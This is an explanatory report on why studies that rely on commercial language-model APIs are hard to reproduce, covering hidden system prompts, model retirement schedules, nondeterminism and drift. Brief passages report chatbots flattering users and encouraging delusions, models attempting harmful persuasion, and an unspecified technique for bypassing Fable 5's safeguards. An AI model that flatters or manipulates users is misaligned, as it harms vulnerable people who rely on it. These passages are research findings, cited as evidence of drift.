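# API Access for Independent Researchers as a Condition of Funding, and the Reproducibility of Studies That Use Commercial AI Models

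## What it means to reproduce a study that used a commercial AI model

Researchers in many fields now use large language models, programs that reply to text with text, for part of their work. The best-known models are commercial. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps the model on its own computers, and a researcher's program sends it text and receives replies over the internet through an API (application programming interface). If the company alters the model or stops serving it, other researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the papers on language technology published since 2023 use a commercial model. One proposed remedy ties research money or public computing time to guaranteed model access for outside researchers.

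Suppose a team of political scientists wants to know whether newspapers have become more hostile to immigration. They collect 10,000 news articles, half from 2014 and half from 2024. In autumn 2025, they use a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, to label each one as hostile or not hostile. The model labels 30% of the 2014 articles and 36% of the 2024 articles as hostile, and the team publishes the rise of six percentage points.

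Much of the appeal is the low price. A human coder who spends three minutes on each article needs 500 hours to code 10,000 articles. A model would read about 10 million tokens, at roughly 1,000 per article (tokens are the word fragments providers charge for). OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna, a newer small model, at $0.10 per million input tokens, so reading the whole set would cost about a dollar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million for the company's most capable line, or about $100 for the set. Output costs extra in both cases.

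### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction re-runs the original experiment with the same articles, instructions, settings and model. Dong and colleagues use "reproducibility" in this sense. A replication tests the same claim with new data or another model. A second team might label different newspapers, or pay human coders, and see whether hostility still rises. Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that research on withdrawn models "can no longer be replicated", although strictly only reproduction has become impossible.

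If a replication with other newspapers finds no rise, the first team may have made a mistake, or the newspapers may differ. A reproduction rules out the second explanation by using the same newspapers. It also lets a sceptic change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instruction, and check whether the six-point rise remains.

The second team can't expect identical labels, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even when the model hasn't changed (nondeterminism), and its answers can also change over time while the company serves it under the same name (drift). The team therefore has to decide how close is close enough, and the percentage of matching labels is a poor guide. Suppose 3% of the labels in each year change. If every label is equally likely to flip, the 2014 figure goes from 30% to about 31.2% and the 2024 figure from 36% to about 36.8%,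 so the rise shrinks only from 6 points to 5.6. But if all the changed labels from 2014 flip to "hostile" and all those from 2024 flip the other way, both years come to 33% and the rise disappears.

### One article's way through the API

The team's program sends one request per article. The team controls some of the steps that turn each request into a label but cannot see others.

| Step | What happens | What the team can record |
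|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The program joins the team's instruction to the text of the article | Everything |
| Settings | The program names a model and sets whatever options the provider allows | Everything it sets, but not always the provider's defaults |
| Provider's instructions | The provider may add text of its own | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
| Filters | Separate software may stop the request or the answer | A refusal, if the API reports one |
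| Model | The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the provider's software picks one, again and again | The model's name, the date and the access route |
| Answer | The API returns text and some data about the request | Everything that arrives |

The team can easily record its settings, but it controls fewer of them than it once did. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and researchers who wanted stable labels used to set it to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, which the team could use to estimate how strongly the model favoured "hostile" over "not hostile". According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 drops temperature for every model and returns an error if a request includes it, so an old script may fail before it labels anything.

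The provider's own instructions are harder to identify. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without supplying it, and got the right answer. Willison then added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model to speak French. The model gave the date in French, so the added prompt had not replaced the provider's hidden one.

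A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, suggests that a hidden date can override one given in the instructions. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three gave that date, but the fourth, the same gpt-5-mini snapshot that the newspaper team used, gave the hidden date of 12 February. This evidence is anecdotal, with only one reported answer per model. Still, if the team's instruction mentions "the current government", a date that the team never wrote could change some labels. The problem is probably worse in research where models play the people in a simulated society, because hidden prompts can keep the simulated people from showing the behaviour the researcher wants to study, according to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026).

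Providers publish some of their rules. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and has a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override. But researchers can know these rules without having the exact text that the model received with each article.

Researchers can sometimes tell when a filter has blocked a request. On several Anthropic models, a safety classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests, can decline to let one through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the researcher's program then receives a normal response with a refusal mark and a policy category. In the newspaper study, if the classifier blocks reports about chemical attacks, and those reports are more hostile than the rest, leaving them out biases the result. Anthropic suggests sending a refused request to another Claude model. This supplies the missing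 labels but means that two models do the labelling, so the team should record which model labelled each article.

The team knows the model itself only by name. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. The guarantee does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each token, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In 2023 OpenAI described a partial aid, a code called system_fingerprint that is returned with the answer and identifies the configuration behind it. Researchers can store the code and see when something has changed, but not what. OpenAI cautioned that answers can occasionally differ even when the codes and settings match.

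Researchers may also receive a model's answer without its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before giving a label, but according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the API for Claude Haiku 5.5 omits that text unless the user asks for a summary.

An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the returned text to attribute to the language model and how much to the rest of the system. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. It is specific to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, so that others can use them only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download, store and run the weights of an open-weight model. If a research team runs one on its own computers, the model receives only the team's instructions, and the team can archive the exact file. The provider's steps in the table then no longer apply, though hardware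 and software can still cause small differences and the developer may well keep the training data secret.

### Snapshots, deprecation and retirement

To re-run the newspaper study, a second team must first know which version of the model it used. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and providers have usually labeled it with a date, as in gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. A family name such as GPT-4o covers several snapshots. OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o in 2024, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that the default version under the family name can change with each release. Some names, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, are designed to change models. That name always points to a recent ChatGPT model, which OpenAI replaced on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November.

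A model name without a date can refer either to one fixed version or to whichever snapshot is newest. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has given its snapshots names without dates, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is one fixed version, whereas the older claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the most recent dated snapshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a single snapshot, also without a date. A reader therefore has to know each company's naming rules to tell which version a paper used. Of the 56,359 mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues collected, only 14% specify an exact snapshot. They add that the access route also matters, because a researcher can reach the same model through its developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and the version and default settings can differ between them.

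Companies withdraw models in two stages. A company first deprecates a model, which means it announces the withdrawal, normally with a date, and keeps serving the model in the meantime. It then retires the model (OpenAI says "shut down" or "sunset"), after which requests fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the newspaper team's snapshot as deprecated on 11 June 2026 and due to shut down on 11 December 2026, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the suggested replacement. A replacement may be enough for a business that wants its software to keep working, but a reproduction needs the original model.

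Retiring a model leaves the rest of a study's materials intact. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003, the researchers Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study. Others could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could repeat the process that had generated the data.

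### Instrument or object of study

The newspaper study uses the model as an instrument, in place of a team of human coders, to support a claim about newspapers. In other studies the model is the object, as when researchers test whether one company's chatbot leans left or right. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction when they defend papers that probe newly released systems, where the newest model is "not a design choice but the object of study".

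The distinction matters most once the model is no longer available. If the newspaper team has published its labels alongside the articles, a sceptic can read a few hundred and count the errors without running any model. Dong and colleagues' own audit, which is an instrument study, shows how much such checks can establish. They had an open-weight model, Gemma4-31B-it, extract the names of the AI models used in 74,029 papers. They then compared 425 of the extracted names with the papers by hand and found 94.6% of them correct. A second model repeated the whole extraction and agreed with the first 96.7% of the time. Neither check would have needed the original model to still be available. Without that model, however, a sceptic cannot find out whether a differently worded instruction would have led it to different labels.

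When a study is about a particular model, it can't be reproduced on a different one, because a bias test on another chatbot only yields a finding about that chatbot. Saved answers still show that the product once gave them, and sometimes that is enough. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for what they call existence proofs, such as a demonstration that a system can produce a certain harmful output. But the claim that a chatbot leans left also covers its answers to questions no one has asked it yet, so testing that claim requires the same version of the same product.

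The role of hidden instructions also depends on what a study measures. They contaminate the measurement in the newspaper study, but they are part of what researchers want to measure when they test what voters encounter in a chatbot. An API may even be the wrong place to run such a test. Anthropic's apps, for instance, begin each conversation with a system prompt that the company updates from time to time and publishes only in part. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, those updates do not apply to the API.

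Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models unsuitable for most work that evaluates, compares or explains language models. Their judgment concerns inferences about models, so it applies most strongly to object studies and affects the newspaper study only through the quality of its labels. A paper that asks whether gpt-5-mini labels articles as well as human coders do may look like the newspaper study because it uses news articles, but it is an object study because its claim is about gpt-5-mini.

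Reproducing a study that used the model as a tool requires the snapshot to remain available long enough for others to check the work. If it doesn't, saved outputs and a substitute model can allow a partial check. Reproducing a study of the model itself requires access to the exact version tested, including for researchers whose findings the company may not welcome.

### Independent researchers and the funding condition

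A researcher is independent if the company behind the model neither employs nor directs them. A professor who pays for API use from a grant qualifies, as does one who uses free credits from the company, provided that the company has no say over the questions or the results. A contractor the company hires to test its model before release does not qualify. Employees of a rival firm would qualify under this definition, though a funder may want to exclude them.

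Structured access lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights private.

Under the proposal, funders would provide money, computing time or credits only if independent researchers can use the model in question. Depending on the funder's terms, the recipient would have to meet this condition before the support starts or for as long as it lasts.

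## How retired and withdrawn models make studies impossible to re-run

Companies retire commercial models long before researchers stop using the papers that relied on them. The snapshot used in the newspaper study, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, lasted 14 months. For studies that used such a model, a guarantee of access helps only if it also requires the company to keep the model running or bring it back.

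### From release to retirement

A newly released model is active, meaning that customers can use it and it has either no end date or a tentative one. Anthropic also has a legacy stage before deprecation, for models that will receive no more updates. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise a minimum notice period between deprecation and retirement. OpenAI's period depends on the type of model, while Anthropic's is the same for all public releases.

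| Type of model | Minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07: 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | gpt-5.3-codex: 6 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only about 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: about 3 months |
| Anthropic, all public releases | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |

OpenAI does not always seem to give its minimum notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that its remaining GPT-4o snapshots, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it lists no reason for shutting down these models. In a thread title on OpenAI's community forum, a poster complained of a shutdown "without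 required notice".

In late 2024, Anthropic promised six months' notice before retiring any but its oldest models, and at launch it guaranteed each model until a stated date at least a year away. It now gives customers 60 days' notice and a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. A model can remain available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December.

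A second team can lose access to a model well before it retires. OpenAI deprecated gpt-4-32k on 6 June 2024, a year before its planned shutdown, but closed it to new users after eleven days. Anthropic's 2024 rules also shut new customers out of deprecated models. Under such a rule, the original authors can keep re-running their study while most of their critics can't. Neither company's current definition of "deprecated" includes this restriction.

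The warning may also miss the people who need it. Both companies email customers who are still using the model. A team that finished its labelling a year ago probably won't get the email, nor will a sceptic who has only just read the paper, so they have to look up the retirement date themselves.

Some studies also depend on services around the model, such as fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a hosted model further on its own examples. Since 7 May 2026 OpenAI has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from its remaining fine-tuning customers. An organisation that had never used the service can therefore no longer repeat a 2025 study's fine-tuning of an OpenAI model on hand-coded articles, even if the underlying model is still running.

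A model's end date also depends on how researchers access it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, so researchers who used ChatGPT lost the model eleven months before the last API users will. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it hosts, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages itself. Microsoft keeps a separate list for OpenAI's models, and some versions on it have a retirement date but no deprecation period. Separate dates can help researchers, because a cloud company may still serve a model that its developer has retired.

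### The newspaper study's remaining 87 days

The model dates below are real, and the journal's dates are invented.

| Date | The study | gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | The team labels 10,000 articles | Active, no shutdown date announced |
| 15 January 2026 | The team submits the paper | Active |
| 15 May 2026 | Reviewers ask for a test with a reworded instruction, and the team runs it | Active |
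| 11 June 2026 | The team revises the paper | OpenAI announces the shutdown |
| 15 September 2026 | The journal publishes the paper | Deprecated, 87 days left |
| 11 December 2026 | | Shut down |

The paper is published eleven months after the labelling and 87 days before the model is shut down. In those 87 days, a second team has to notice the paper, obtain the articles, write its own program and run it. A team that must first apply for a grant has almost no chance. If the reviewers had taken three months longer, the paper would have appeared after the shutdown. If they had also waited until then to ask for the reworded test, the original team could not have run it on the same model.

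The choice of model affects how long readers have to re-run a study. They would have had 76 days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 121 days with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot a year older than the one the team used. In October 2025 no shutdown date was public for any of the three models, so the team could not have known which would stay available longest.

OpenAI has also changed the replacement it suggests. By November 2026, its list named GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-5.6 Terra. Two teams that followed the official advice at different times could therefore have tested the same finding on different models.

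### Codex, March 2023

Codex was an OpenAI model for writing computer code that many researchers had built on. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay from that week, reports 96 computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv with "Codex" in the abstract since August 2021. The essay treats this as an undercount because the search missed papers published elsewhere, but the search could also have included papers that mentioned Codex without using it. About a hundred papers is a fair reading of this evidence, which doesn't support the essay's "hundreds".

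After criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex if they filled in a form and the company approved them. It was unclear who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and the access was only "for a limited period of time". These terms may have been enough for someone finishing a project, but they did not guarantee access for a researcher who wanted to check a published result a year later.

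The reprieve probably lasted about nine months. In its deprecation history, OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for the Codex model code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. OpenAI does not explain the second date, but it may mark the end of the researcher programme.

OpenAI told Codex users to move to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings, so a different result on GPT-3.5 could not show that the original paper was wrong. OpenAI has since named GPT-4o as the replacement for Codex, but GPT-4o is also about to be retired.

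The essay was also pessimistic about newer models, because OpenAI then promised to keep a snapshot for only three months. The first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, actually ran for three years, until 26 March 2026. But on 10 January 2024, ten months after its release, OpenAI restricted it to existing users.

### How much published research has lost its model

Two audits from 2026 measured the extent of the problem. Dong and colleagues took 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of research on language technology, as it stood on 24 June 2026. They extracted the model names from the papers, then looked up each version on the lifecycle pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

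Since 2018, 20,575 papers have used a closed model from at least one of these three companies, including 47.8% of those published since 2023. Of these papers, 14,723 (71.6%) use at least one model that its provider had deprecated, and 7,067 (34.3%) use at least one that had been retired. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), none of the closed models used from the three companies is still available.

The last figure comes closest to counting the studies whose closed-model experiments nobody can repeat. A paper that compares five models counts toward the 34.3% as soon as one of them is retired, although a second team can still run the other four. The 71.6% includes papers whose deprecated models still answer requests. Dong and colleagues record the same day for the release and the deprecation notice of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any paper that used either model counts as depending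 on a deprecated model from the start.

One company's announcement can also change these figures substantially. The number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, probably in large part because OpenAI deprecated GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the oldest GPT-4o snapshot on 22 April 2026. Their shutdown date was 23 October, four months after the audit's cut-off. GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 papers, so the share of papers with a retired model is almost certainly higher now than 34.3%.

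Many of the dates are inferred, because only 14% of the mentions name an exact snapshot. Where a paper gives only a family name such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues use the family's retirement date, reasoning that providers typically withdraw a whole line at once. But OpenAI shut down GPT-4's first snapshot seven months before its second, so a paper that names only "GPT-4" could have lost its model in March or October 2026. Another 28% of the mentions match no dated release, so the researchers call their results lower bounds. The unmatched mentions justify that label, but the inferred dates could be too early or too late.

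Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how long models remain available after the biomedical papers that use them are published. They used a GPT-4o snapshot to identify the models applied in each study from 61,077 abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Restricting the list to the 50 most common models left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. Commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions. In 41.6% of them, the model was already retired when the paper came out or had a retirement date within the next two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Two people checked the extraction on 50 papers and found it 96.2% accurate, which is reassuring, though the sample was small.

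The median probably overstates how long models will remain available after future papers are published. It covers only models with a known retirement date, and most of those mentions concern GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI served for unusually long. The average gap between publication and retirement was 660 days for GPT-4, 708 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 345 for GPT-5 and 98 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Of the 172 papers that used Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it. The audit stops in March 2026, and including later papers would lower the GPT-5 average because they will appear closer to the December shutdown.

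The 41.6% is out of date as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which account for 1,302 and 124 papers, had no shutdown dates when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates. Both models are now due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so any of those papers published in the two years before then belong in the at-risk group. If all of them were published in that period, the share would rise to about 58%. The true figure is probably nearer to 58% than to 42%, since 72% of all the mentions date from 2025 or early 2026.

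The audit's own extraction step will soon be impossible to repeat through OpenAI's standard API. It ran on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which will be unavailable there four months after the audit's publication in September 2026. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight model for the other audit and recorded the exact version of the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat that extraction.

Dong and colleagues' 71.6% and Wolfrath and colleagues' 41.6% measure different things, so they don't show that the problem is worse in language technology than in medicine. Dong and colleagues count papers and read them in full, including the lists of every model compared. Wolfrath and colleagues count mentions in abstracts, which often name only the main models. Dong and colleagues check a model's status on one day in June 2026, while Wolfrath and colleagues check whether it retires within two years of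 publication. A June 2024 paper that used GPT-4 adds to the 71.6%, because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4 by June 2026, but not to the 41.6%, because the model stayed available for 28 months after publication. Wolfrath and colleagues also drop mentions of plain "ChatGPT", whereas Dong and colleagues keep such papers in their total even though they cannot date the model.

Both audits show a heavy dependence on OpenAI, whose models appear in 95% of the closed-model papers in the ACL Anthology and make up 65.7% of the mentions in the medical audit. A funder that secured lasting access from OpenAI alone would therefore cover most of the affected papers in these two fields.

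### Withdrawal by government order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models running.

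The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access to the models on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

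A 19-day gap would delay most studies without ruining them. Research on how a new model behaves in its first weeks is an exception, since nobody can collect those answers afterwards. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also added safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks before it restored access. If a security researcher ran the same prompts on 11 June and 2 July, the model might refuse different ones, even if its weights were the same.

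No notice period would have prevented this. OpenAI's minimum notice periods have an exception for safety and compliance, and Anthropic's 60 days apply to retirements, not government-imposed suspensions. The order was aimed at foreigners and affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving a team in Chicago while cutting off a team in Berlin that was trying to reproduce the Chicago team's work. Dong and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for countries to consider building their own AI capacity.

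### What Anthropic promises to keep

A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and store the record, partly out of concern for the possible welfare of AI systems. OpenAI makes no comparable promise on its lifecycle page, but says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown and refers them to its sales team.

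Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not give researchers access to retired models. Anthropic lists the loss to research among the downsides of retiring a model, but it puts the expense of serving many models first and says only that it is exploring ways to keep a few of them available. On its lifecycle page, it says it hopes to make past models available to the public again "at some point". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment as more than any other lab had offered and identified practical access to older models as the main remaining task.

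Preserving a model's weights keeps later access possible. A funder could negotiate to pay Anthropic to serve Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, which would be impossible if the company had deleted the weights. But Anthropic's promise to preserve them lasts only as long as the company exists.

Anthropic has made one exception so far. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept the model in its chat product for paying subscribers and in the API for people who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve requests liberally but is not committing to do the same for every future model. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, which does not show which models published studies depend on. Both audits count Opus 3 as retired, but a second team that wants to re-run work from the 278 papers in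 which Dong and colleagues found it can still ask Anthropic for the original model.

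## Why the same model gives different answers at different times

A second team that still has access to the original model may get different labels from it. The provider's software picks the model's words partly at random, and its computers can round numbers differently from one run to the next. The provider may also have released a new version under the old name. The request also passes through other software, sometimes another firm's, which can change without notice. Anyone checking whether a published result was wrong has to tell these causes apart, because each has a different remedy and researchers can apply only some of the remedies themselves.

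### Random choice of words

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the newspaper team had offered the model three answers, "hostile", "neutral" and "unclear", and that these answers scored 2, 1 and 0 for one ambiguous article.

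| Temperature | "hostile" | "neutral" | "unclear" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, and the model labels the article "hostile" every time.

The newspaper team could not have chosen that setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a poster quotes the error message returned for a request with a temperature of 0.2. According to the message, the model accepts only the default of 1. The poster's corrected code uses gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, the same snapshot the team used.

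Where the provider allows it, a low temperature reduces the variation but also changes what the team measures, because an article with a 66.5% chance of the label "hostile" now always gets that label. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) is brittle, since it works only on exactly the same model. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise without changing the expected result.

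If the team needs one label per article, it can take the most common answer from several runs, although this also shifts the expected result. If the model labels an article "hostile" 70% of the time, a single run gives the minority answer 30% of the time, a majority vote over five runs 16%, and a vote over eleven runs 8%. Five runs cost five times as much as one, but with a small model that is still only a few dollars.

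Much of the randomness cancels out when many labels are combined into a percentage. In the worst case, every 2014 article has a 30% chance of being labeled "hostile" and every 2024 article has a 36% chance. With 5,000 articles from each year, the six-point rise would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Sampling therefore can't explain the team's main result, though it could easily explain a difference between two small newspapers with 50 articles each.

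### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models give different answers to identical requests. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again give 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,230 + 8 to 1,240.

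A server groups requests into batches to save time, and the size of these batches varies. Its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches, so the scores for one newspaper article depend slightly on how busy the server is, although no text from other users' requests enters the answer. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip runs in parallel, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this explanation is incomplete, because repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

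These differences are tiny, and they change a word only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But each new token depends on those before it, so one changed word can change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

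Thinking Machines then rewrote the three kinds of calculation responsible, so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The deterministic software is slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The company described its code as largely unoptimised, so the gap can probably shrink.

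Researchers can install this fix themselves on an open-weight model, but only the provider can install it on a closed one. The risk also grows with the length of the output, because rounding errors can change any token. A bare label is only one or two tokens long, while a model that reasons first, as the newspaper team's does, can produce a thousand tokens before it labels an article.

Comparing texts word for word is thus a poor way to check a reproduction. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to two small open-weight models through commercial APIs and on their own machines, with the models set to always select the highest-scoring token. The API and local outputs never matched exactly.

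A better check starts by measuring how much an unchanged model's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test. The researcher draws two samples from the same model and treats the difference between them as the noise level. This requires one extra run, but the original team has to do it while the model is still available.

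### Drift

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking them whether certain numbers were prime. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. These figures first drew attention to the study, and many users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took it as proof.

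In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answers "prime" would score 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, as one expects from fine-tuning, but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of ability.

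A later version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The 84% can be consistent with the claim that the March version was guessing, because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about four composites in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that labels even numbers composite and all others prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

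The revised paper also supports the interpretation that the model's behaviour had changed. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly just answered "No". Its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% and made almost no difference to the June version's.

Someone who re-runs an old prompt gets a different result whether the model's behaviour has changed or it has lost an ability. A new prompt may bring back the old behaviour, but it can't restore a lost ability.

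Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest changed greatly while its name stayed the same. They had a second model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded the chatbot's responses over 20 turns. In a benchmark from August 2025, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouragement of delusions had been about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreement. In October, on the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behaviour was far more common. GPT-4o showed roughly the same rates both times, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change. The reversal is also probably too large to be noise, even though 14 conversations is a small sample.

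Preview models can change during a single project. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) presents a test of whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. While the test was being designed, Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. On some of the most extreme topics, such as committing violence, the last version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

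Long series of measurements are rarer. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, gave four GPT models the same task at intervals over 18 months, using the same prompts and test set each time. The models had to predict a material's bandgap (the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct) from its chemical formula.

| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
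|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change on 20 November 2024 that they describe as undocumented. OpenAI lists a GPT-4o snapshot with that date, so the jump may well have happened because one dated version replaced another under the family name. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because the largest deviation tends to grow with the number of measurements, and the table gives no noise level from repeated runs on one day. Some or all of GPT-4's 9% could therefore be noise.

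Drift can also damage studies that don't use a model to generate text. For years, researchers have compared language models using the Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that the API had first scored in 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The texts were identical, so the scoring service must have changed.

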